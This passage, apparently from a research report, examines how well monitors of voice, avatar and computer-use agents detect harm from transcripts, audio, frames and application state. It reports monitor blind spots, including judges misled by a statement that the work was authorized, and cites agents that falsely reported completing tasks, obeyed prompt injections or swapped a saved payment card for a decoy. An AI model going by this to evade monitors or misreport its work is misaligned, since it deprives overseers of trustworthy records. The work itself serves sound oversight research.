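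About 59% of patients' turns on these calls are one or two words long, compared with 13% in a standard collection of acted emotional speech. Two patients answered similar questions with "Some of the time", and human annotators heard frustration in one answer but not the other.

The full test covered 714 turns from 30 calls, of which 140 were frustrated. Thirty-nine of the frustrated turns were a single word. Five models read the transcripts, and each flagged only 3 or 4 of those 39, including the same three turns in every case. A simple classifier that knew only the number of words in a turn reached a balanced accuracy of 57.3%, where guessing gives 50%, so some of the apparent skill at detecting frustration may just be a tendency to flag long turns.

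Michael and colleagues then gave the models the audio. In one run, they instructed the model to listen for delivery when it received audio and to attend to the words when it received text. In the other, they gave the same instruction for both. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, from using audio instead of the transcript.

| Model | Told to listen for delivery (95% interval) | Same instruction for both |
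|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | +3.0 together (−1.0 to 7.5) | −0.1 and +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −3.5 (−6.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | −8.6 (−14.1 to −1.6) | −5.7 |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | −10.6 (−16.5 to −3.6) | −1.2 |

The interval for the two Gemini 2.5 models' gain includes zero, so there may have been no benefit. When both inputs came with the same instruction, every model's interval includes zero. When told to listen, the two small open models clearly did worse with audio, and Gemini 3.8 Flash probably did too.

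Models that clear turns as not frustrated are wrong less often with audio than with a transcript, an advantage that overall accuracy does not show. A monitoring system decides which turns a person does not need to check, so Michael and colleagues looked at turns that both Gemini 2.5 models marked as not frustrated on all three attempts. Of the turns cleared from the transcript, 13.0% were in fact frustrated, compared with 6.9% of those cleared from audio, a difference of 6.1 percentage points (interval 2.2 to 10.4). But the models cleared only 333 turns from audio, compared with 578 from the transcript, so a person would still have to check 381 turns with audio and 136 with the transcript.

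Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at detecting one-word frustration. From audio, it flagged 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns, but also 77 of the 278 that were not frustrated. In the 24 calls where the researchers kept the natural mix of turns, the published figures imply that about 10 of its 77 one-word flags were correct. With the shared instruction, it caught 4 of the 39. The 2.5 models are due for retirement, and their successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also caught 4, even with the instruction to listen. An operator who relies on a model to detect frustration from audio would have to test it again after every upgrade.

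These numbers come from one agent in one clinical service, and the researchers chose calls likely to contain frustration. Three people labeled the first six calls, but only one labeled the other 24. The annotators could also listen to the surrounding conversation, while the models were given each turn on its own. This missing context explains only a little of the gap, because adding the agent's question on the first six calls raised the number of one-word turns caught from the transcript only from 2 of 21 to between 3 and 5.

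Michael and colleagues also trained a detector on the clinical recordings themselves. Its overall score of 71.6% matched the best model's, but it missed all 18 frustrated one-word turns in the 24 later calls. More training data might help, though very short turns may contain too little sound to measure reliably.

### How the agent itself sounds

VoxParity and the clinical study both concern the caller's voice. There is much less evidence on the agent's delivery, which was the problem with the cancellation fee in the boiler call.

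*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment. In it, 36 people in China used a mock shopping site and a question-answering service with a synthetic female voice speaking Mandarin. The voice could be neutral, authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain. With an authoritative voice, the share of people choosing the option the researchers wanted them to choose rose from 22.7% to 77.3% in question answering, where that option was false, and from 2.9% to 61.7% in shopping.

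Effects that large would be remarkable if tone alone caused them, and there are reasons to expect smaller ones elsewhere. The participants were young, with an average age of 22.6, and were recruited through personal contacts. The researchers also adjusted the texts slightly to suit each voice, so the wording varied along with the tone. The baseline was only 2.9%, which makes the paper's headline increase of more than 2,000% a poor guide to how other products would fare. Still, the results suggest that tone matters. A friendly or emotional voice often worked best at moderate strength, while an exaggerated urgent voice could put people off.

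The changes in the voice were modest. At its normal setting, the authoritative voice averaged 238 hertz in pitch, against 248 for the neutral one, and spoke about 13% more slowly. In a separate check, 24 listeners could usually name the style of a voice but could barely tell a normal version from an exaggerated one. Users influenced this way may have little to complain about afterwards, so complaints are a poor substitute for a record of the sound.

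Zhang and colleagues chose the voices themselves, so the experiment does not show that agents adopt such tones on their own or that companies deploy them. It also tested urgency as a way to hurry a decision, whereas the boiler agent used speed to blur a condition. Research on written persuasion, such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), cannot provide the missing evidence because text conversations have no voice to vary.

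Current voice models can change their delivery on request, though unevenly. In *SpeechParaling-Bench*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked five models to shift tone within a single sentence, such as from happy to sad. A judge model compared each attempt with a baseline model's and gave one point for a win and half a point for a tie. In English, Gemini Audio scored 61 out of 100 and GPT Audio 53, while two Qwen models scored under 10. Gemini Audio was also the English baseline and another Gemini model was the judge, so the ranking deserves some caution. The ranking matters less here than the ability to change tone, which means that approving an agent's script does not settle how the agent will read it.

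Most tests of an agent's delivery measure whether it suits the situation. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) scored whether a spoken reply fits the user's mood in both wording and tone, and found that speech-to-speech models did no better than cascades. This test would catch a cheerful answer to a grieving caller, but it was not designed to detect an agent using a warm tone to sell a service plan.

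An agent can also start to sound like someone else. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o described rare cases during testing when the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The model is now old, and those cases don't show how often current agents do this. A text log of such a call would still list the words under the agent's name, with no sign that the voice had changed.

Speaking pace is easy to check without a model that processes audio. If the operator logs how long each stretch of speech took to play, a program can divide the number of words by that time. An agent that reads out 35 words of terms in 7.5 seconds is speaking at 280 words a minute, which would stand out in a call that otherwise runs at 150. The calculation works even if the operator deletes the audio afterwards, but it can't detect a flat tone or false warmth.

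### Monitors that listen

The obvious remedy for everything except pace is to give the monitor the audio. *SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task that should be easy, noticing that a speaker's voice has changed. The study used three versions of each of 606 dialogues: the original, one in which software converted one of the speaker's five turns to a voice of the opposite gender, and one in which it converted a turn to a similar-sounding voice. Twelve audio models listened to the five turns and a reference recording of the speaker, then judged whether the voice stayed the same.

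The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of 64.7% and caught 71.6% of the gender switches. Lee and colleagues then added the other speakers' lines as text, expecting the context to help, but all twelve models missed more than half of the gender switches. GPT-4o-audio's detection rate fell from 32.8% to 6.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 70.3% to 3.3%. The conversations read smoothly, and most models seem to have treated that as evidence that nothing was wrong.

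For changes of voice, it is probably better to run a separate check on the audio alone, even though giving a monitor the transcript as well seems natural. Lee and colleagues also tried speaker embeddings, which represent voices as lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar they are. The better methods picked the closest match from three candidates 93% to 99% of the time. Their yes-or-no verdicts were much worse because those depend on where the cutoff is set. One method caught 88.4% of gender switches but accepted only 36.0% of unchanged dialogues, while another caught 38.4% and accepted 91.8%.

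An operator can check its own agent's voice more easily because it knows which voice the agent should have and can set the cutoff using thousands of normal recordings. Applying the same method to callers would create voiceprints, which are personal data.

Tone is harder to recover from a transcript than a speaker's identity. *When Text Misleads* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContraTalk, a set of 501 multiple-choice questions about recorded conversations. Strong text-only models got more than 90% right on the 168 questions where the words and the voice support the same answer, but between 33% and 48% on the 333 where the words suggest a plausible answer that the voice contradicts.

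Eight models that listened to the audio scored between 34% and 47% on the same conflicting questions, and the best did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the transcript. They chose the answer that the transcript wrongly suggested in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. Lu and colleagues selected these questions because the text misleads, so the scores don't predict accuracy on ordinary calls. But the results show that a monitor can receive the decisive evidence and still answer from the words.

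Audio sometimes helps a monitor detect harmful content and sometimes gets in the way. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) made 24,000 variants of 100 harmless spoken dialogues, replacing one turn in each with unsafe content at one of five severity levels. The replacements changed both the words and the emotion, so the study does not test tone alone. Judges scored each dialogue's safety from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured the drop in average score at the severity level where the score fell least.

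A text-only Llama model had the largest fall, 0.457, when it read exact transcripts. None of the three audio models in the main comparison had a fall above 0.280. Llama's fall shrank to 0.282 when it read transcripts from Whisper-Large, even though Whisper-Large got only about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. A few wrong words can matter a great deal if they express the threat or the insult.

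Adding audio to the transcript left Qwen2-Audio almost unchanged (0.229 to 0.231), while MERaLiON was most sensitive with audio alone. Audio was more useful for ranking cases by severity. For deception, judges using both inputs ranked 76% of pairs correctly, against 61% from transcripts alone. Ivry and Watanabe also scrambled the audio, which made the words unintelligible but kept the rhythm and loudness. Some judges still reacted, which means they use the sound, but the reactions were small and not always in a useful direction.

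Human raters who had both audio and text recognized 97.2% of a sample of the unsafe dialogues, but they also marked 15.3% of the safe ones as unsafe.

Models that monitor audio can also report features that are not in the recording. When Bartelds and colleagues asked voice systems to name a speaker's accent, GPT Realtime 2 mostly named the country that the script described. When an Australian read a passage about Italy, it labelled the accent Italian and cited features that were not in the voice. Yang and colleagues had the same problem when they tried using general audio models as judges. An auditor who receives a report of "a pressured tone" therefore needs to be able to play that part of the recording.

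Many of the models in these tests are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the clinical results are a reason not to assume so, and Mangla also found that newer releases did not reliably act on sound more than older ones did.

### Putting the sound into writing

A promising approach is to describe the sound in writing before anyone judges the call. Lu and colleagues used software to extract features such as pace, hesitation and overlapping speech, and added them to the transcript as text. On the conflicting questions, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 33.0% to 43.2% and Sonnet 4.5's from 47.7% to 50.5%. Yang and colleagues trained separate analyzers on sentences that were each spoken in several tones, so that the words gave no clue to the answer. A text model then graded the speech using the analyzers' labels, and its grades agreed with human ratings better than a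 single audio model's grades did.

VoxParity suggests how much good notes could help. When Mangla added a sentence describing how the caller sounded, a model that read only the exact transcript scored 0.76 on calls with a cue, compared with 0.57 for the best audio system without such a note. But the notes came from the instructions used to generate the recordings, so they were always right. A real transcriber that added tags for emotion and background sounds raised the score by only 0.06 (0.00 to 0.11). When Gemini-3.7-flash was asked to write its own note before acting, it tended to understate what it heard, describing a sobbing caller as "stressed and weary".

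Notes like that can mislead a reviewer just as a wrong word can, and nobody can correct them once the recording is gone. They work better as a way to find the parts of the audio worth hearing than as a replacement for it.

A firm that keeps the audio also needs a monitor that can judge it accurately, as the 100 boiler calls from earlier show. Sorting those calls perfectly by whether the agent hurried through the terms cut the errors from 20 to 9. Suppose the firm instead uses a monitor that detects hurrying only as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro detected frustration in one-word answers, catching 59% of cases and wrongly flagging 28% of the rest. It would raise about 24 false alarms and miss about 9 harms, making 33 errors in total, compared with 20 if the firm passed every call without listening. The firm might still reasonably accept the extra review, because the monitor would catch 11 harms that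 a transcript audit passing every call would miss. If the firm has kept the recordings, it can also run a better monitor on the same calls later.

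## Video, and events that fall between saved frames

Suppose the heating firm moves its bookings from phone to video calls and gives its agent a face. The agent now smiles as it reads out the $40 cancellation fee, and a slide beside it lists the terms. The transcript could be identical to the phone call's.

### How an agent gets a face

A real-time avatar is a synthetic face that moves in step with an agent's speech. In LiveKit's design, the agent sends its spoken reply as audio to a separate server, which generates matching video and publishes both directly to the call. This avoids the delay of sending the video back through the agent's program. But because the program never handles the video, its log can't include any frames unless something else in the call records them.

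Tavus, a company that sells avatars, generates every frame live and offers more than ten emotional states, which a developer can change mid-conversation. Customers can create a face from a short video or a single image. Telnyx sells a meeting agent whose avatar lip-syncs to everything the agent says.

Recall.ai makes software for meeting bots. According to its guide *Send AI Agents to Meetings (Output Media)*, the bot runs a webpage that the developer controls and streams the page's sound and picture into a Zoom, Google Meet, Teams or Webex call. The page can display an avatar, slides, a chart that updates during the call or a video clip that the agent plays at a chosen moment. The clip might be stock footage or something a video model generated for a customer on the call. A logged tool call might include the clip's file name or the prompt that produced it, but an auditor would need the file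 to know what the customer saw.

### What a script leaves out

A script or caption omits the avatar's expression and gestures, as well as any text on the screen. Gestures and expressions can change the meaning of a sentence, as when an agent says "most people choose this one" and points at the more expensive plan. On-screen text can supply missing information or contradict what the agent says. If the boiler agent said "the usual terms apply" while the slide showed the fee, someone reading the transcript would wrongly conclude that nobody told the customer. The agent could also say $40 while the slide shows $14. On-screen text is the easiest part to keep, since an application that builds its own slides already has the wording and can log it with the time it appeared.

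A script also doesn't show whose likeness the agent used. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters when someone fakes a known person. The study asked 501 people which of 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump were real. Half were fabricated, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were right 57% of the time from a transcript, 64% from silent video, 81% from audio and 86% from video with sound.

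Those fakes used voice actors. In a second experiment with improved video, participants recognized 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic voice. A reviewer watching an avatar call would probably do worse, because video models have improved since then and the face would usually be less familiar than a president's. The operator can settle the question more reliably by logging which avatar it used and whose photograph or video the developer supplied to make it.

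### What the makers record

Tavus does not record calls by default. The developer can start a recording from the customer's side of the call once the customer has joined, or set Tavus to start one automatically about a second after the avatar joins. The recording goes to the developer's own cloud storage as a video file. Automatic recording works only in rooms that Tavus hosts, so a developer who sends the avatar to a meeting elsewhere has to arrange the recording separately. According to an earlier version of Tavus' *Conversation Callbacks*, Tavus saved the chat history and returned it after a conversation, but there was a recording only if the developer had enabled one. If the developer had left recording off, an auditor would have the text of every call but no video.

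The gap in Recall.ai's recordings is harder to close. They can include the agent's audio if the developer enables it, but they cannot currently include the agent's video or shared screen. An auditor might therefore see a customer frown at a slide that the recording doesn't show. The developer controls the webpage, so the application could save its own copy of each slide and clip, with the times it displayed them.

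LiveKit's Agent Console displays an avatar's video beside the audio waveforms, events and transcript, and lets a developer watch a live session as a hidden participant (Dwyer, 2026, *Debug voice agents in real time with Agent Console*). This helps someone watching at the time, but an auditor who hears of a complaint a week later needs a stored copy.

### The chance that a saved frame shows an event

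Full video needs far more storage than text, so an operator may prefer to save a still frame every few seconds. Recall.ai streams an agent's picture at 15 frames a second, so saving one frame every four seconds keeps one in 60.

Suppose an event lasts d seconds and the operator saves a frame every Δ seconds. If the event starts at a random moment, the chance that at least one saved frame shows it is

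min(1, d/Δ)

If a frame is saved every Δ seconds and an event lasts d seconds, the wait from the start of the event to the next frame is equally likely to be anything from 0 to Δ. The frame shows the event only if that wait is shorter than d, so an event shorter than Δ has a d/Δ chance of appearing. With a frame every four seconds, a one-second event has a 25% chance of appearing, and a two-second event has a 50% chance. Any event that lasts four seconds or more will appear. If the gaps between frames vary, the formula still holds with the average gap, provided the event is shorter than the shortest gap.

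Many events, such as a nod or a price change on the screen, can only be recognized from at least two frames. If frames are saved every Δ seconds, an event that lasts d seconds, where d is between Δ and 2Δ, has a d/Δ − 1 chance of appearing in two of them. With a frame every four seconds, a five-second event has only a 25% chance of appearing twice. A single frame also gives little information about duration. A disclaimer that appears in exactly one frame may have been on screen for a tenth of a second or for nearly eight seconds, and only the longer display would have given the customer time to read it.

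The formula can be badly wrong when the event and the frame have a common trigger. Suppose an agent clicks "Confirm", waits two seconds and takes a screenshot. If the website shows a banner for one second immediately after each click, the screenshot will miss it every time, although the formula predicts that one in four screenshots would catch it. If the banner lasts three seconds, the screenshot will always catch it. An operator who relies on such screenshots could add a few at random times, so that no type of event is always missed.

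### Agents that look every few seconds

This problem already affects computer-use agents, which operate software through its screen by clicking, typing and scrolling. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the agent takes a screenshot, chooses an action, carries it out, pauses briefly and takes the next screenshot 3 to 5 seconds after the last. The agent receives no sound. It also misses any message that appears and disappears between two screenshots, as does a monitor reading a log that saves only what the agent received.

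Li and Shi built a software layer that samples the screen continuously, about three times a second. It keeps up to five frames between actions, skipping any sample in which less than 1% of the pixels changed. It also transcribes speech. At each step the agent writes a short description of what is new on the screen, and this text stays available after the software drops older images.

They tested the layer on 100 browser tasks that involve moving images or sound, such as following a meeting, reading a rotating set of reviews or responding to a message that disappears on its own. The table shows how many tasks each model completed with ordinary screenshots and with continuous observation.

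| Model | All 100 tasks | The 10 tasks with brief messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 → 82 | 4 → 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 → 57 | 2 → 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 → 69 | 0 → 9 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18 → 55 | 0 → 5 |
| Fara-7B | 17 → 34 | 4 → 3 |

On the ten podcast tasks, which depend on speech, all five models scored zero with screenshots alone and between 3 and 9 with the new layer.

Only part of these gains comes from seeing and hearing more. The layer also gives the agent a tidier input, including a list of the buttons and fields on the page. That change alone raised Claude's score from 38 to 57, and the frames, speech and descriptions together raised it from 57 to 82. Each figure comes from a single run. Two repeats of Claude's best result gave 78 and 76, so differences of a few points mean little.

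The extra frames added only 1 point to Claude's score, but 10 when the agent also described them in words. How the software chose the frames made no measurable difference. Gemini 3 Flash did worse with the frames. It completed 45 tasks with the full layer and 57 when Li and Shi removed only the frames. They traced the drop to the number of images, which made the model less accurate at carrying out actions on the page regardless of what the images showed.

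A monitor doesn't have to click on anything, so that loss may not apply to it. But it may still do no better with every frame than with a few frames and a written description. Li and Shi note that if the agent misreads a number, the error stays in the description, so these descriptions need to be checked against the original, as do written notes on how a caller sounded.

In the boiler booking, suppose the website shows a banner for two seconds saying "Service plan added". If the software took a screenshot every four seconds, starting at a random moment, half of the logs would miss the banner. In those logs, the monitor would see a reasonable click followed by an ordinary confirmation page. At three samples a second, the software would always catch the banner, but it would catch a flash of a tenth of a second only about 30% of the time. It need not save every sample, because most screens are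 still most of the time. In Li and Shi's tests, only about 28% of steps produced any extra frame.

### Whether watching helps a reviewer judge honesty

Research on human liars gives little support to the idea that watching a speaker makes a reviewer better at spotting false statements. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no training or aids and were right about 54% of the time.

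People were worst at detecting lies when they watched silent video. In studies that compared media directly, they did worse with silent video than with a written transcript, by 0.28 standard deviations across ten comparisons. Transcripts, audio and video with sound did not differ significantly. Honest people also fidget when they are nervous, but Bond and DePaulo suggest that people expect a liar to fidget and look away, and that silent video gives them little else to go on.

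In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) repeated the comparison without the silent video. They asked 246 people to judge eight short accounts of bad experiences, four true and four invented, from audio, a transcript or video with sound. The medium made no significant difference, although they had expected video to distract people from the words. The table compares both studies with the experiment on fabricated speeches. The figures for Bogaard and colleagues are averages of their separate scores for truths and lies.

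| What people received | Is the speaker lying? Bond and DePaulo | Is the speaker lying? Bogaard and colleagues | Is the speech fabricated? Groh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Compared only within studies | 49% | 57% |
| Silent video | 50.5% | Not tested | 64% |
| Audio | 53.0% | 50% | 81% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 47% | 86% |

People in the 2026 study did no better than guessing in any medium, so the results don't rule out that video helps when lies are easier to detect. Earlier results are mixed. In some experiments, people detected lies better from audio alone than from video with sound, while in others there was no difference. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review saw each statement in real time, typically for under a minute, whereas an auditor can replay a call and compare it with other records.

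Sound and picture helped people recognize the fabricated speeches because the fabrication was in the sound and picture. They helped people much less in judging honesty, because demeanor is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. It is probably an even poorer guide for an avatar, whose smile may come from an emotion setting. A recording of the boiler agent's face is good evidence of what the customer saw, but an auditor should check the firm's price list to find out whether the fee was $40.

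Software has had mixed results in detecting human lies. MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news site, reports experiments in which AI judges received audio or video of people. In one, the judges correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. If lies and truths were equally common, overall accuracy would be 53%, and a monitor with this bias would flag four in five honest speakers. A classifier built for the task did better in *Deception Detection Using Multimodal Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Swedish speakers. Speech and facial movements together worked better than either alone, and accuracy was highest, at 71%, when the classifier also received data from the listener. Video can therefore contain usable evidence that untrained people miss, at least when the speaker is human.

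None of these experiments asked a monitor to review an avatar agent's calls, so we can't use them to estimate a monitor's recall or false alarm rate on such calls. A direct test would keep the script fixed and vary the avatar's expression, gestures and slides, so that only some versions misled the customer. Monitors would then review the same calls from the transcript, the audio, sampled frames or the full video. Until someone runs such a test, operators have better grounds for checking the slides and the avatar's identity, which have definite right answers, than for asking a monitor whether the face looked sincere.

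## Clicks, keystrokes and the state they change

The customer in the boiler call got her $15 service plan on the booking website, but even a complete log of the agent's clicks there would not show it.

A computer-use agent works in the screenshot-and-action loop that Li and Shi describe. A program called a harness passes the screenshots to the model and carries out the actions the model outputs. For example, click(412, 380) clicks 412 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 380 from the top. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this loop to test agents on 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, and saved the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots at every step. A text log of the same sessions would include the reasoning and actions but not the screenshots.

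An agent that works through a command line leaves a clearer log than one that clicks on a screen. The command "rm invoice.pdf" specifies both the action (delete) and the file. A logged click specifies neither, and its effect depends on what was at that point on the screen when the agent clicked. It could confirm a booking, tick a box or land on an empty part of the page. Typed text falls in between, because a keystroke log contains the words but not necessarily the field they were typed into.

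### Four records of one click

Suppose the ticked box for the service plan is below the visible part of the booking page, and the agent never scrolls to it. The table shows four ways to record the moment the agent clicks "Confirm".

| Type of record | What it contains | What a monitor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | click(412, 380) at 14:03:07 | The agent clicked somewhere |
| Named element | A click on the button "Confirm" on the page "Book a service" | The agent tried to confirm a booking |
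| Screenshots before and after | Friday at two with a "Confirm" button, then the message "Booking confirmed" | The website accepted a booking for Friday at two |
| Application state before and after | One new appointment, and one new service plan at $15 a month | The customer now pays for a plan |

The plan appears only in the application state. Screenshots would also have shown it if the agent had scrolled down or the confirmation page had listed it.

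Turning a click's coordinates into the name of the element clicked takes extra software. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder built to compare how blind people, sighted people and agents use computers. For every click, it saves the cursor position, the element under the cursor, the application, the window and the time. It gets the element names from the interface that Windows provides for screen readers. That interface covers a browser's tabs and address bar but misses changes inside a web page, so the recorder also needs a browser extension. The extension saves the structure of each page as it loads, which would probably include the ticked box even though it was off screen.

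The name of a clicked element doesn't always show what the click did. Clicking a ticked box clears it, so a click on "Add service plan" could mean that the agent accepted the plan or declined it. Different inputs can also have the same effect, such as clicking "Save" and pressing Ctrl+S. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each action with what it does, what it acts on and what changes as a result. If selecting a button closes a dialog box, the label includes both. The paper's software inferred these labels from recorded sessions and matched manual labels for 77% to 87% of actions, depending on the type of label, so an auditor relying on them would be misled about roughly 13% to 23% of actions.

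Better labels would not help with the service plan, because the agent never clicked the box and a click log records only clicks.

### The same judge with different evidence

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, measured how much the choice of record matters. Each comparison used the same language model as the monitor, which they call a judge, with the same definition of harm, and varied only the evidence. The trajectory judge received the task instruction and the agent's tool calls and final message. The state judge had read-only tools for inspecting what the agent had left behind, but did not receive the tool calls or final message. A combined judge had both kinds of evidence.

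The judges were tested on three sets of tasks. In the browser tasks, the harms included stealing passwords and payment cards and damaging data saved in the browser. In the file tasks, the agent had a command line, and the harms included copying private files, recording keystrokes and destroying documents. The third set was OS-Harm, an existing benchmark of 150 recorded desktop sessions that people had labeled safe or unsafe. The table shows how many real harms each judge caught. "Either judge" means that the trajectory judge, the state judge or both flagged the session.

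| Tasks | Harms | Trajectory judge | State judge | Either judge | Combined judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 22 | 5 (23%) | 21 (95%) | 21 (95%) | 20 (91%) |
| Files | 44 | 30 (68%) | 39 (89%) | 41 (93%) | 40 (91%) |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 (67%) | 39 (64%) | 47 (77%) | 42 (69%) |
| All | 127 | 76 (60%) | 99 (78%) | 109 (86%) | 102 (80%) |

The browser result fits the difference between clicks and commands. Twelve of the 22 browser harms damaged saved data. The state judge caught 11 of those 12, and the trajectory judge caught none. In one task, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The trajectory showed the agent saving a card, which looks harmless unless the reader knows another card was there before.

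With only 22 harms, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 10% to 43% for the trajectory judge and 78% to 99% for the state judge. They don't overlap, but the calculation is only valid if the tasks are independent, and several tasks are variants of one another. The agent attempted each browser and file task only once, and Setia and colleagues did not repeat the judgments to see whether the verdicts were stable.

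The source of the labels matters more than the sample size. In the browser and file tasks, a separate check of the software's state decided whether harm had occurred, which favors a judge that inspects the state. People labeled OS-Harm by reviewing trajectories, which favors a judge that reads trajectories. On all three sets, the judge whose evidence more closely resembled the evidence behind the labels did better. The gap on any one set therefore poorly predicts what an operator would find in its own logs.

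The comparison is also less clear in OS-Harm, because its sessions are recordings, with no live software to inspect. The state judge worked from recorded screens, the initial files and accessibility trees, which are text descriptions of the elements on a screen. The trajectory judge received a written caption of the final screen. The test was therefore closer to comparing a text log with a screen recording.

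On OS-Harm's 86 harmless sessions, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms, the state judge 14, the combined judge 14 and the either-judge rule 15. Some of the state judge's 14 may have been real harms that the human reviewers could not find in the trajectory, but nobody has checked. In the browser tasks, neither the trajectory judge nor the state judge raised a false alarm over 53 harmless sessions, though the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of them. The file tasks included only one harmless session, too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

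If an operator had 10,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful, and the OS-Harm rates applied, the trajectory judge would catch 67 of the harmful sessions and raise about 690 false alarms. Flagging every session that either judge flags would catch 77 and raise about 1,730 false alarms, so each extra harmful session caught would bring about 100 more false alarms. This ratio would probably be much better in browser work, because the trajectory judge missed most of the harm there.

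### Harms that only one judge caught

The state judge alone caught 33 of the 127 harms, the trajectory judge alone caught 10, and both missed 18. Many of the harms that only the state judge caught were ordinary actions with an unusual target. For example, when the agent copied private data to a different folder from the one in the original task, the trajectory judge often took the copying for routine work, because a command shows its effect but not whether that effect is harmful.

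Eight of the 10 harms that only the trajectory judge caught were in OS-Harm. In these, the agent had obeyed an instruction it should have refused but left the software mostly unchanged. Three of these were prompt injections, in which text inside a document or web page gives the agent new instructions. The trajectory judge caught all 12 of OS-Harm's prompt injections, and the state judge caught 9. The gap was wider when Setia and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge on half of the benchmark. It caught 5 of 6 from the trajectory and 1 of 6 from the state. The software's final state may not show whose instructions an agent followed, or that it attempted something and failed.

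A state judge also needs a record of the earlier state. In one file task, the agent deleted documents, and the state judge could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed, although the trajectory contained the delete command. In another task, the judges that could inspect the state did not blame the agent for malicious entries in a system file, because the entries appeared to predate its work. The benchmark counted this as a missed harm, but its own evidence suggests the judges were right. In the boiler booking, an order that includes a service plan proves little unless the auditor knows the customer had no plan that morning.

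The timing of the check also matters. In a keystroke-recording task, the state judge inspected the computer before the harmful effect had appeared, so it would have needed to check again later. The trajectory already contained the agent's actions.

### Two separate judges or one

A combined judge, given both sources of evidence, caught 102 harms, compared with 109 for the either-judge rule. The gap was one harm in the browser tasks and one in the file tasks, and most of the difference came from OS-Harm. With GPT-4.1 on half of OS-Harm, the combined judge caught 23 of 30 harms and the either-judge rule caught 25. These differences are too small to establish that the combined judge is worse, but there is no sign that it is better.

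The abstract also reports that the combined judge missed more harms than the state judge. According to the detailed results, that was true only in the browser tasks. Over all 127 harms, the combined judge caught three more than the state judge.

Setia and colleagues found a much clearer difference in how the judges worked. On OS-Harm, the state judge averaged 24.1 tool calls per session, 18.5 of which gathered evidence. The combined judge had the same budget but averaged 12.6 calls, 7.4 of which gathered evidence. A judge given an account of what happened seems to do less checking of its own. In one payment-card task, the state judge found the harm, while the combined judge, which had the same tools plus the trajectory, cleared the session. But making fewer calls can also be efficient when the trajectory already answers some of the questions. On OS-Harm, the combined judge caught slightly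 more than the state judge with about half the calls.

Similarly, when Lee and colleagues gave audio models the text of a conversation, the models became worse at detecting that a voice had changed. In both cases, a plausible written account seems to have made a model attend less to the other evidence.

Part of the advantage of two judges may come from having two attempts, since any second opinion adds some catches and some false alarms. Setia and colleagues did not compare their pair with two runs of the same judge. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for a related task, checking whether agents had completed their work on an Android phone. With the same number of runs, replacing one repeat with a run that could also inspect images improved agreement with the correct answers, which suggests that different evidence helps more than repetition.

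Separate verdicts are useful even to an operator who can't handle all the false alarms. The two judges disagreed on 24 of the 147 OS-Harm sessions on which both gave a verdict. A person who reviewed only those 24 would find 14 harmful sessions. They would not catch the errors the judges shared, including another 14 harmful sessions that both judges cleared.

### The agent's own account

Most logs end with a message from the agent reporting what it did. An auditor with little time may rely on this message, and so may a language model. VeriCUA, a program Sun and colleagues built to check whether an agent finished its task, is designed not to. It labels each piece of evidence as attested or asserted. Attested evidence comes from the software, such as a file, a database record or a screenshot taken after the action. Asserted evidence includes the agent's reasoning and its completion message.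 An assertion can suggest where to look, but it can't by itself establish that the agent met a requirement.

In one Android task, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. VeriCUA read the phone's media store and rejected the report. A model that judged from the final screenshot accepted it, and so did a checking program that another model had written for the task.

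In tests on a phone, a desktop computer and scientific software, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion reports, more than either alternative in every test, but still accepted about a fifth. If undecided cases count as unconfirmed, it also failed to confirm 12% of the real successes on the phone, 29% on the desktop and 40% in the scientific software. The false reports concerned unfinished work, which is not always harmful, but a customer can lose money if an agent says it has canceled a payment when it hasn't.

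A truthful account can mislead as well. Setia and colleagues took two tasks in which the agent copied private files and ran each one three times with each of five wordings of the text around the command. The harmful command and its result were identical in all 30 runs. The trajectory judge caught 4 of 6 harms when the task asked for a short confirmation of compliance, and 1 of 6 when the task also opened with a statement that the work was authorized. The state judge caught the harm in all 30 runs.

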